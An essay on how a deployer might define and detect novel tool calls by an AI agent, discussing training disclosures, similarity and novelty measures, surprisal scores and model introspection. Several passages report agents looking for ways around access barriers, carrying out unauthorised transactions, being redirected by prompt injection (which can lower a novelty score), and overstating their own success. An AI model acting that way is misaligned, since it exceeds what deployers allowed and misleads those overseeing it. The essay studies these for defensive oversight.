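# Defining a new action for an AI agent whose training data its deployers do not know

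## Why would a deployer want to know whether an action is new, and what do they know about the agent's training?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. Many organisations run agents on models that another company trained, and have never seen the training data. Many of them would like their agents to stop or ask before doing something new.

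Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service that can look up orders, send messages and refund payments. For six months, every refund has gone back to the card used for the purchase. Then a customer writes that her card has expired, and the agent proposes a refund to a bank account whose number appears in her email. Nobody at the shop has seen the agent do this before. The refund may be sensible, or it may be a mistake, or fraud by someone who has learned what to write to get a refund from the agent.

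The proposed refund is a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the arguments passed to it, here an amount and an account number. A trace is the ordered record of the tool calls in one run. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish the model developer, who trains the model, the system deployer, who builds and operates the system around it, and the user, who gives the system a goal. One company can hold several of these roles, but the shop is only a deployer. Shavit and colleagues point out that a deployer often knows the domain better than the developer does. The shop knows its refund rules and its history of fraud, but very little about how the model came to propose this refund.

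### How training shapes an agent's actions

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}; \theta),$$

where $w_t$ is the $t$-th word of a text of $T$ words and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Training changes $\theta$ until each actual next word gets a high probability. A model that has been through this stage has met a great deal of writing about refunds, and probably the manuals of several payment systems, but it has never issued a refund.

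Next, the developer fine-tunes the model, training it on examples of good output, sometimes for one particular domain, so that it produces more like them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in its notice on model training. In this method, the model writes several responses to one prompt, human reviewers judge them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and the developer uses their judgments to train the model further. For an agent, the examples and the judged responses can be whole traces.

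In the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks, the developer gives the model a task in an environment with working tools, lets it try many times, scores the attempts and strengthens the choices that led to high scores. This stage matters most for actions because the model learns from its own tool calls and their consequences. It learns, for example, whether to retry after an error, check an account number or ask before paying. The stage is also hard to describe as "training data" in the ordinary sense, because the material consists of tasks, simulated tools and scoring rules, and the model generates most of the traces itself during training. The developer therefore has no finished collection of documents to list, and the tasks are among the things it least wants competitors to copy.

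A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of situations and actions in the data and tasks from all its training stages. An action is in distribution if actions of its kind appear there reasonably often, and out of distribution if they appear rarely or never. For example, a refund of €41.20 is in distribution if training included thousands of refunds of similar sums, even if none was for exactly that amount. Song and colleagues give the standard test, which estimates the probability $p(x)$ of an input $x$ under the training distribution. The input counts as in distribution if $p(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$, and as out of distribution if it is lower.

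The difficulty is in estimating $p(x)$, whether from the training data or from a stand-in. Song and colleagues observe that a language model's training data are often inaccessible or too large to explore, and that measures made for a single task do not carry over because language models handle so many kinds of task. The estimate also depends on how specifically one describes the action, since "a refund" may be common even if "a refund to a new bank account" is not.

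Statisticians also distinguish two ways the world can drift from the training data. The inputs can change, as when customers begin to send kinds of requests that were not in the training data. Or the inputs can stay the same while the right response to them changes. The second may apply to a shop whose rules forbid refunds to bank accounts. The model's response to an ordinary refund request would be correct at most other companies but is wrong at this one, and a test of the inputs alone will not detect the difference.

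### Two reasons to hold an unfamiliar action

A deployer would want to know whether an action is new partly because a model may be less reliable on inputs unlike its training data, and its confidence may stay high when it is wrong. The evidence is strongest for older neural networks that classify images or short texts. Song and colleagues report that these networks can be highly confident and wrong on such inputs.

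For agents the evidence is thinner, partly because developers train for general competence and partly because they publish few suitable measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes tests that the company built after training had finished. In one of them, the agent meets a barrier that it ought to respect, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The 19% failure rate justifies some caution in unfamiliar settings, but there is no matching figure for barriers that the model had met in training, so the test cannot show how much of the failure comes from unfamiliarity. On this evidence, deployers have fair reason to review a new action, but little reason to forbid it just because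 it is new.

The other reason is that an odd action may be a sign that something has gone wrong. In an attack called prompt injection, someone redirects an agent by planting instructions in text it will read, such as an email or a web page. The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected prompt injection attacks against GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks for supplies to bake a Japanese cheesecake and whose agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. In OpenAI's deliberately confusing simulated workplaces, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 38.0%. In such cases, the action differs from what the agent normally does in that job, and a deployer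 can notice this without knowing the training data.

A deployer can act on either reason with a novelty gate, a program that gives each proposed tool call a novelty score and, when the score passes a threshold, stops the call or sends it to a person. The score measures how far the call lies from some body of past actions. The gate is a kind of guardrail, which *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an algorithm that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and decides whether and how to intervene. Novelty checks were rare among guardrails at that time. Of the six software packages the paper compared, only one offered out-of-distribution detection.

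A false alarm occurs when the gate holds a harmless call, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless calls it holds. A miss occurs when the gate lets a harmful call through. Both terms refer to harm, although the gate measures only novelty. If the customer's card really has expired, holding her refund is a false alarm, even though the gate was right that the shop had never seen such a refund. If a thief gets a refund to a stolen card in the usual way and for a usual sum, that is a miss. A lower threshold catches more of the harmful calls that look at all unusual, but it also holds more harmless ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day would leave staff with 100 of them to review every day. False alarms also make the agent less useful in unusual situations, which are part of the reason to deploy an agent. Shavit and colleagues count the ability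 to cope with unexpected circumstances among the things that make a system agentic, and their example of a system that lacks it is rule-based customer service.

Deployers could use a simpler rule and have the agent ask before any action with serious consequences, whether or not it is new. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy like this that covers purchases and certain messages. In the same simulated workplaces, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, and by GPT-6 Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. For the shop, the equivalent would be to approve every refund by hand. That would catch the odd refund, but someone would also have to review several hundred ordinary ones. A novelty gate is attractive because it would send only the odd one to a person.

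### What developers disclose about training

The shop could at least settle the question of reliability if it could look up whether the developer had trained the model on refunds to new bank accounts. Lawmakers in Europe and California have required developers to publish some information about their training data, so the shop could check how closely that information covers such refunds.

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Models on the market before that date have until August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of the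 summary, which must cover every stage from pretraining to the last adjustments. The summary need not give the exact mix of sources, and it states the amount of data only in three broad bands; for text, the top band is anything above 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The template has no field for training tasks or environments. It lists human-generated data from reinforcement learning as one example under "other sources", where a narrative description is enough. The Commission mentions companies that build on somebody else's model, but it expects them to assess the diversity of the data, for the sake of non-discrimination and linguistic and cultural variety.

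OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, reports synthetic examples for "instruction following, reasoning, coding, multimodal understanding, safety, and evaluation", and data that experienced professionals created to represent real-world knowledge work. It names no tool, environment or individual task, so the shop cannot tell whether the training included refunds at all.

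OpenAI is not unusual. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness. By early December 2026 its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab thinks need one but for which it could find none. GPT-6 Astra's summary had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness; the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had a C and a D+. Only one entry, which covers two models from the developer Pleias, scored A+ on both. Even top marks would not help the shop much, because the grading method follows the template and chiefly measures whether people can use a summary to exercise their rights over data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) built the method from 242 metrics in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. A summary may also not describe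 the deployer's particular model. In August the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticised Google for issuing a single document for a family of models despite significant differences in how it had trained them.

Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that a California law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose the sources and owners of their datasets, the number and types of data points, and some other attributes. Johnston thinks the companies are not taking the law seriously. The statute uses the phrase "high-level summary", and the first filings gave no more than that. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings as broad and generalised, without detail on any specific dataset.

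Voluntary disclosure has been shrinking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found an average of 40.69, down from 58 the year before. An unknown part of the fall comes from rewritten indicators and added companies, but training data were among the most opaque topics in every edition. Two of the new indicators are close to the shop's question. One is whether the developer discloses which capabilities or tasks it optimised for after pretraining. The other is whether it measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports. No company did this adequately, even though public benchmarks should be the easiest place to establish whether a model had seen something before. Stanford CRFM's accompanying *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers the Claude 4 models of 2025, gives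 Anthropic zero for the purpose of its synthetic data and for the mix of subject domains, both of which the company withholds as proprietary.

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a model, cover the model's behaviour in more detail than its training. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra states that the company taught the model "what common sense looks like in agentic environments" but does not list the environments. It also states that some of the alignment tests lie outside the training distribution. OpenAI can say this because its staff know what went into training, but outsiders have to take the statement on trust.

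None of these documents would let a deployer decide whether training covered a particular action. At best, the answer to the index's question about tasks would be an entry such as "customer service with payment tools", which would not show whether training included refunds to a bank account. Even a complete list of tasks would not show whether the model was trained to take an action or to avoid it. OpenAI's training penalises unauthorised actions when they arise, so payouts to unverified accounts could be common in a model's training, and therefore in distribution, even though the developer tried to train them away. The only record the shop can read in full is its own six months of traces, in which every refund went back to the card used for the purchase.

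## New compared with what, and described how?

The refund to a bank account is new compared with those six months of traces, but it is ordinary if one describes it only as "a refund". The claim that an action is new is therefore incomplete until someone specifies three things. The reference set is the past actions with which the action is compared. The description level is how finely one describes the actions before comparing them, from the tool name alone to every argument and its effect. The rule of comparison is how far an action must differ from the reference set to count as new.

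Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, came to much the same view of AI systems in general. Their definition needs a record $E$ of what a system has experienced, a function $D$ that measures how dissimilar two items are, and a threshold $\delta$. An item $x$ is novel when

$$\min_{e \in E} D(e, x) > \delta,$$

which means that even the closest item in the record is more than $\delta$ away. The description level enters through $D$, which can respond only to details that the description keeps. Since anyone can change the record, the function or the threshold, Boult and colleagues conclude that every task has infinitely many theories of novelty. They let $D$ depend on the task, so that two different items can have a dissimilarity of zero. For a shop worried about fraud, two refunds to the same card might count as identical even if the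 agent sent them with differently worded messages.

### Three reference sets

When judging whether a model is reliable, the relevant reference set is its training distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that this is several distributions, one per training stage, and that an input can be familiar in one and new in another. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be ordinary in pretraining but out of distribution for the stage in which the model learned to follow instructions. If the model then fails, it fails because it misread the instruction, and it may have all the knowledge it needed.

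Wang and colleagues call a distribution fully observable if a representative sample of it is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset are available, and unobservable if there is no sample. Developers' published summaries make the training distribution partially observable at best. Researchers who have the training data can compare other tools with the ones in it. In one experiment, *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) sorted tools by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools, then compared the groups' success rates. The shop cannot repeat this with a commercial model because it has no list of the training tools.

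The shop's own logs are complete, but they cover only six months and include whatever mistakes nobody noticed.

A record of approved actions is a different reference set because it contains only what a trusted person has checked and allowed. Suppose the agent sent a 20% discount code to every customer who complained last month, and nobody at the shop agreed to this. The discount is in the logs but would be new relative to the record of approvals, so a gate that used the logs would let it continue. An action can also be approved but absent from the logs, for example if a manager wrote a rule allowing bank refunds for expired cards before any customer asked for one.

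The following table compares the training distribution with the deployer's logs.

| | Familiar in this deployment | New in this deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the model** | A refund to the card used for the purchase | A refund to a bank account, if the model's training with payment tools included such payouts |
| **New to the model** | A daily entry in a stock program that the shop wrote for itself | The first time the agent records a fire loss in that stock program |

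The shop's logs show whether the agent has done something there before (the columns), but the shop can only guess what the model practised in training (the rows). This matters because there are two reasons to hold an unfamiliar action. The model may be unreliable at it, which depends on the row, or it may be a sign of fraud or error, which depends on the column. A gate built on the logs would hold the bank refund even if the model had practised thousands of them, and would pass the stock entry, for which training offers no assurance. Passing the stock entry is less worrying because six months of correct entries are good evidence that the model can make them, though weaker evidence about the fire loss.

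Changing the model moves actions between rows but not between columns. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) separates novelty in an environment from novelty relative to one agent's experience, and notes that two agents meet the "same" novelty relative to experience only if their earlier experiences were identical. If the shop switches to another developer's model, an action that the old model took safely a thousand times may be new to its replacement, though the logs will still list it as familiar.

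The level of description also affects the rows. *Toolcompass* (2026) gives an example in which experience with amazon.search_products should help an agent use spotify.search_songs, a tool it has not seen before. The second tool's name is new, but its function is familiar because both tools search a catalogue. The shop's stock program may be familiar to the model in the same way, as another database used through a form.

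### How finely to describe an action

Suppose the shop's agent also bills suppliers for faulty goods that customers have sent back, and it proposes to email an invoice to a supplier it has never billed. The action is familiar if described by tool name, because the agent sends hundreds of emails a day. It is new if described by recipient, but familiar if described by purpose, because the agent recovers the cost of faulty goods every week. If the description includes every argument, down to the invoice number, this action is new, as was every earlier invoice.

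Adding detail to a description can make a familiar action count as new, but it cannot make a new action count as familiar. Sorting emails by recipient produces different groups from sorting them by purpose, and neither description is a more detailed version of the other. The shop therefore cannot choose between them just by deciding how much detail to use.

A definition of a new action must choose which descriptions to use when comparing actions. A theorem that Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 shows that using every possible description and counting how many two actions share does not avoid this choice. For example, two yes-or-no features of an email, whether the recipient is known and whether the attachment is an invoice, give four kinds of email. Any selection from the four kinds corresponds to a possible description, so there are $2^4 = 16$ descriptions, including odd ones such as "the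 recipient is known if and only if the attachment is an invoice".

Most people would say that an invoice to a known supplier is more like an invoice to a new supplier than like the shop's customer list sent to a stranger. A description that fits both invoices must include their two kinds and can include or omit each of the remaining two, so there are $2^2 = 4$ such descriptions. By the same calculation, the known supplier's invoice and the stolen customer list also share 4, one of which is the odd description above. With $k$ features there are $2^{2^k}$ descriptions, and any two emails that differ in at least one feature share exactly a quarter of them. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because on such a count an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

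In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson sets out the assumptions that lead from this arithmetic to the absurd conclusion that everything is equally similar. The assumptions are that every description counts as a property, and that similarity depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they do not. The problem arises even with 16 descriptions, so it does not require an infinite number of them. Blumson argues that many ways of counting only some descriptions as genuine properties lead back to the same conclusion. His own solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are.

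The psychologist Amos Tversky had proposed a weighted measure in 1977. In his model, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the features chosen to describe each thing, $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. If $a$ is the proposed action and $b$ a past one, the shop could make $\alpha$ large and $\beta$ small. An unfamiliar recipient would then lower the similarity a great deal, while the absence of a feature that the past action had would hardly matter.

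Watanabe's theorem shows that any novelty score depends on a choice of features and weights. This includes scores based on an embedding, which represents each action as a list of numbers. Its features and weights are set during training, usually out of the deployer's sight. But the theorem does not make all choices equally good. For example, a shop that has lost money to false bank details has good reason to give weight to the recipient and none to the file format.

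The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that even such reasons could support a general notion of similarity. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, he argues that whether two actions are instances of the same behaviour "depends upon how we take them". Someone who swats a fly and is told "Do that again" may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the movement. In another of Goodman's examples, a spectator at an airport check-in notices the luggage's shape and colour, the pilot cares about its weight, and the passenger cares about its destination and owner, so each would group the bags differently. The shop's accountant and its fraud investigator would probably group its emails differently too.

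Goodman adds that once we name the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" is superfluous. For example, "these two emails are similar in having the same recipient" means only that they have the same recipient. If the shop knows it is worried about new recipients, it can drop the novelty score and write a rule that holds any invoice sent to an address outside its supplier list. It still needs some measure of similarity for dangers it cannot name in advance, and for those dangers it has the least guidance on how to set the weights. Goodman grants that similarity is clear enough when context confines it closely, so his argument is much stronger against an all-purpose novelty score than against one that a shop has made for refund fraud.

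If the purpose is to prevent harm, the shop could use whichever description best predicts harm in the data. But one case belongs to many classes, and its estimated probability depends on which class one counts. Philosophers of statistics call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if one counts all spectators, 10% if one counts former Boy Scouts and 33% if one counts Canadians. Counting only Canadian former Boy Scouts doesn't help, because Alfred is the only one and there are no others from whom to estimate.

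The invoice raises the same difficulty. Suppose that losses have resulted from one in 5,000 of the agent's emails, one in 20 of its first emails to new business contacts, and none of its 300 invoices for faulty goods. The proposed email belongs to all three groups. The shop could count only first invoices to new suppliers, but it may have only six of those, and it will have no identical cases.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If two predictive models disagree about many cases, those cases form a class of their own, and the outcomes in that class will show that at least one of the models is wrong. A shop with enough data could choose this way between a gate that describes emails by recipient and one that describes them by purpose. It would need to know which past emails did harm, and harmful emails are rare and sometimes go unnoticed. The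 reference class problem prevents the data alone from determining the probability that this particular invoice is harmful, but a deployer can still learn, over thousands of actions, that one description predicts losses better than another.

### Four rules of comparison

Besides a reference set and a description, the shop needs a rule for deciding whether an action is new. Researchers have used four kinds of rule, based on probability, distance, sequence and events.

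The probability form comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try anything out. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the policy that produced the records and $h$ the history, meaning everything that has happened so far. Action $a$ is new if

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid h) < \varepsilon.$$

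The field needs such a rule because a learning algorithm may badly overestimate the value of actions that the records do not cover, and will then choose them for that reason. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows only actions whose probability exceeds $\varepsilon$, whereas *LASER* (2026) allows any action with a positive probability. A threshold of zero would be useless for a language model, which gives a tiny probability to almost any text. With a positive threshold, the result depends on how specifically the action is described. If the agent is certain to write an invoice but the invoice number could be any of 10,000 equally likely ones, each exact invoice has a probability of 0.0001 and falls below a threshold of 0.001. The deployer must also estimate $\pi_\beta$, which is hard for logs and harder for hidden training data.

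The distance form counts an action as new if it lies further than $\delta$ from every action in the record, as in the definition by Boult and colleagues, so it doesn't require estimating probabilities. In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) compare this with a stricter rule that allows only exact matches, and find the stricter rule too cautious when the records contain few good actions. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the neighbourhoods around enough independently sampled actions closely approximate the full range of actions the policy could have produced.

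The theorem of Mao and colleagues can require a very large number of samples, because that number contains the factor $(2/\delta)^d$, where $\delta$ is the radius and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the description. With ten dimensions, halving the radius multiplies the requirement by at least 1,024. The theorem also applies only to the policy that produced the samples. A deployer could in principle use the shop's logs to map what this agent does at this shop, but not to map its training distribution. Mao and colleagues also compare actions taken in the same situation. A language model agent hardly ever sees the same history twice, so a deployer must also decide which histories count as alike.

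In the sequence form, a run of calls is new if it appears nowhere in the record. Looking up an order and issuing a refund may both be routine, but an agent that issues the refund before looking up the order has produced a new sequence. Many detectors for tool-call traces use some version of this form. An agent with 20 tools can produce 400 different pairs of tool names and 8,000 different triples, so a gate that compares longer runs will count more harmless ones as new.

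The event form looks at the whole history. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) treats an event as a set $E$ of pairs, each consisting of a history and the action that follows it. The event has happened by time $t$ if

$$\exists\, t' \le t : \; h_{<t'}\,a_{t'} \in E,$$

that is, if at some step up to $t$ the history and the action together belonged to $E$. An action is new if it makes the event happen for the first time. For example, let the event be that refunds to one customer exceed €5,000 in total. If the agent refunds €100 to the same card 51 times, every refund is familiar and so is every short run of calls, but the 51st makes the event happen. Theorems about agents that avoid unprecedented events use this form because it can express harms that no single step reveals. It has a weakness of its own, which is that every action makes some event happen for the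 first time, if only the event that the agent has now made 41,207 calls. Someone has to list the events that count.

The forms can classify the invoice to the new supplier differently. It is close to earlier invoices if the distance gives little weight to the address, and the sequence of calls that led to it may have occurred every week. But the event "the agent has billed this supplier" has happened for the first time.

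### New, rare, anomalous, unauthorised and harmful

An action, such as a refund of more than €2,000, is rare if it appears in the reference set only occasionally, say twice in six months. The probability form treats rare and new actions alike. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that records will seldom contain an action whose probability is zero or very small, and that a deployer who looks only at the records cannot easily tell whether the probability is zero or just very small. If a certain kind of refund makes up one in 5,000 on average, a record of 5,000 refunds has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the first such refund to appear will be new to the shop's record, even though that kind of refund was always part of the agent's normal work.

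An action is anomalous if it does not fit the pattern expected in its context, and it can be anomalous without being new. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. If the agent sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, it may make the same sequence of calls that it has made many times for other patients. The paper classes such traces as "seen but abnormal". An anomaly need not come from an attacker. In another of the paper's examples, a faulty tool directs a patient with a cough to psychiatry.

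New behaviour can also fail to look anomalous. In *Deep Learning to Detect Novel Behaviors in Traces*, Fournier defines novel behaviour to include gradual shifts in what users do, new users or features, and rare requests, as well as anomalies such as attacks and bugs. He trained a language model on the system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, from more than a million ordinary web requests. He then tested whether the model's probabilities could distinguish six new behaviours from ordinary ones. Accuracy was 99.48% for a behaviour that affected input and output, but 50.23%, no better than chance, for one that affected connections. Fournier considers these data too simple to represent large real systems, but one such case is enough to show that an improbability score can miss entirely new behaviour.

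Whether an action is unauthorised depends on the deployer's rules and on who has given permission. If an agent has taken an action often, that may suggest people have tolerated it, but it doesn't make the action authorised. The discount codes were unauthorised every time the agent sent them, while a bank refund that a manager has just requested is authorised even if it is the shop's first.

Harm depends on consequences, and Boult and colleagues measure it separately from novelty, as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. They illustrate the difference with CartPole, a simulation in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They changed the simulated world in several ways, each new by their definition, without letting the controller adapt. Over a wide range, changing the strength of gravity or of the controller's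 push did not call for different actions, and the controller performed as well as before. A constant sideways force did call for different actions. It worsened the controller's performance, and stronger forces worsened it more.

Boult and colleagues can calculate regret in CartPole because they know the rules of the simulation and the best action at each step. They note that outside a simulation, one can assign a regret score to something unknown only after the fact. That would be too late for the shop, which has to decide about the bank refund before the money leaves.

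## Can the model itself reveal whether an action was covered by its training?

The shop cannot read the training data, but the model may hold traces of it, since the data shaped the model. The ways to look for these traces depend on one's access to the model. Any customer can ask it questions. Some providers also return the probability the model gave to each token, or word fragment, that it wrote. Anyone with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also examine its internal calculations.

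### Asking the model

The shop could ask its agent how familiar it is with refunds to new bank accounts. The answer would be trustworthy only if the model had some information about its own training, or at least about its own probabilities, which training changed.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, came close to testing this. They questioned 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, and compared the answers with the probabilities that the same models gave to the sentences. Models learn similar things about English, so a model's answers could match its probabilities without any introspection. Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than a second model with nearly identical knowledge would, and found that they did not. A model's answer about whether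 a task is familiar may likewise reflect how common the task sounds to language models in general, rather than that model's own training.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the evidence mixed, describes a model that Binder and colleagues fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to start its answers with arbitrary labels. They then asked it what its first word would be, a question absent from the fine-tuning, and it named the right label more often than before. A model can apparently report something about what training taught it to do, but neither experiment tested whether it could report what its training data contained.

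Such results can have simpler explanations. In one earlier experiment, a model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its internal state while it read about ethical and unethical acts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that a simple classifier that saw only the input could match this kind of performance. The paper also tests whether four open models could tell when someone had tampered with their internal state. The models often reported tampering when only the prompt was unusual, which suggests that they notice something odd without knowing its source. If so, the shop's agent might call an oddly worded request unfamiliar even when it concerns an ordinary refund.

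The shop could instead ask how likely the agent is to succeed, which is closer to what it wants to know. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, put this to three leading models of late 2025 on 100 difficult programming tasks. After reviewing the finished work, the models gave these average estimates:

| Model | Estimated success | Actual success |
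|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If the estimates were consistently too high, the shop could keep records and scale them down. That would not help if successes and failures received the same estimates, and here they nearly did. The usual measure of how well estimates separate the two is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Estimates made before the attempt, which a novelty gate could use, had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that every model tested was overconfident and that reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their success.

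*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the real outcomes of an agent's attempts can turn a weak agent's stated confidence into a reliable early signal of whether it will succeed. The shop could use this method only if it could train the model, and the signal would not show whether the action was in the original training data.

### Surprise as a novelty score

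With token probabilities, the shop can calculate how surprising an action is to the model. The surprise, or negative log-likelihood, of a tool call $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ after a history $h$ is

$$s(x \mid h) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid h, x_{1:t-1}).$$

Suppose that the model chooses the refund tool with probability 0.8, then the original card with probability 0.9 or a bank account with probability 0.05. If it chooses the account, it copies a 20-digit number from the customer's email and gets each digit right with probability 0.99. Suppose also that some card refunds need a random six-digit reference, each digit of which has probability 0.1. Counting every choice and digit as one token gives these scores:

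| Call | Total surprise | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the card | 0.33 | 0.164 |
| Refund to the bank account | 3.42 | 0.155 |
| Refund to the card, with a random reference | 14.14 | 1.768 |

The bank refund has a higher total than the plain card refund, as the shop would hope. But the routine refund with a reference scores far higher than either, because the random digits in the reference are unpredictable. Averaging over tokens, a common way to compare texts of different lengths, makes the bank refund look the least surprising of the three. The shop could avoid both problems by scoring only the choice of destination, but it would then have to decide in advance which part of a call matters.

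An action can also get a low score without having been covered by training. The model gives the account number a high probability because the number is in the email, although it almost certainly never saw that number in training. An email that tells the agent to pay into a bank account may raise the probability of that choice from 0.05 to 0.9, so a successful prompt injection can lower the score of the action it causes.

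In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) measured how much a model's exposure to ordinary text affects its surprisal, which is lower for text the model rates as more probable. The pretraining data for two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, is public, so he counted the exact copies of 747 sentences from six novels in both collections. He then gave each sentence to one model from each family and checked whether surprisal was lower for the model whose family had seen more copies. Using the same sentence for both models removes most of the effect of some sentences being easier to predict than others. Among sentences from the same book, the rank correlation between the difference in exposure and the difference in surprisal was about −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter models, where −1 would be a perfect relation. Exposure therefore explained less than 1% of the variation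 in the difference in surprisal.

Nik Khah also replaced one word in each of 92 sentences with a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house". The model predicted the original better in over 90% of pairs, but the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times, so the preference seems to come from the author's choice of words. Only famous lines, with around a thousand copies or more, stood out clearly. Both collections contain those lines, so he could not separate the effect of exposure from that of fame.

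### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Some strings are likely under almost any language model. To correct for this, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability from the base model, as it was before fine-tuning, by the probability from the fine-tuned one:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}.$$

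A high score means that fine-tuning made a string less likely, which suggests that the fine-tuning data contained little like it. For example, the score is 0.25 if fine-tuning raises the probability of a card refund from 0.2 to 0.8, and 5 if it lowers the probability of a bank refund from 0.1 to 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on newsgroup posts and tested whether it could recognise sentences from film reviews as different from its fine-tuning data. Probability alone had an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked the texts the wrong way round almost every time. Length probably explains much of this, since a long post's probability is the product of many more factors than a short sentence's. The ratio scored 1.000, but film reviews are very unlike newsgroup posts, and several older methods scored at least 0.978 on the same test.

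Short questions provided little text for calculating the ratio, so Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer and scored the question and answer together. When they asked a model fine-tuned for mathematics whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them. This strange answer was clearer evidence than the question alone that the question was outside the model's usual work. The shop might similarly score a customer's request together with the agent's proposed tool call.

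The ratio estimates only what fine-tuning added. If the shop fine-tuned the model, it has that data and can search it. If the developer fine-tuned it, the shop also needs probabilities from the developer's base model, which customers of commercial models usually cannot get.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods start from how probable the model rates the text, then try to correct for texts that are easy to predict anyway. Researchers can check the guesses on models with public training data, but the texts used in training and those left out must otherwise be alike.

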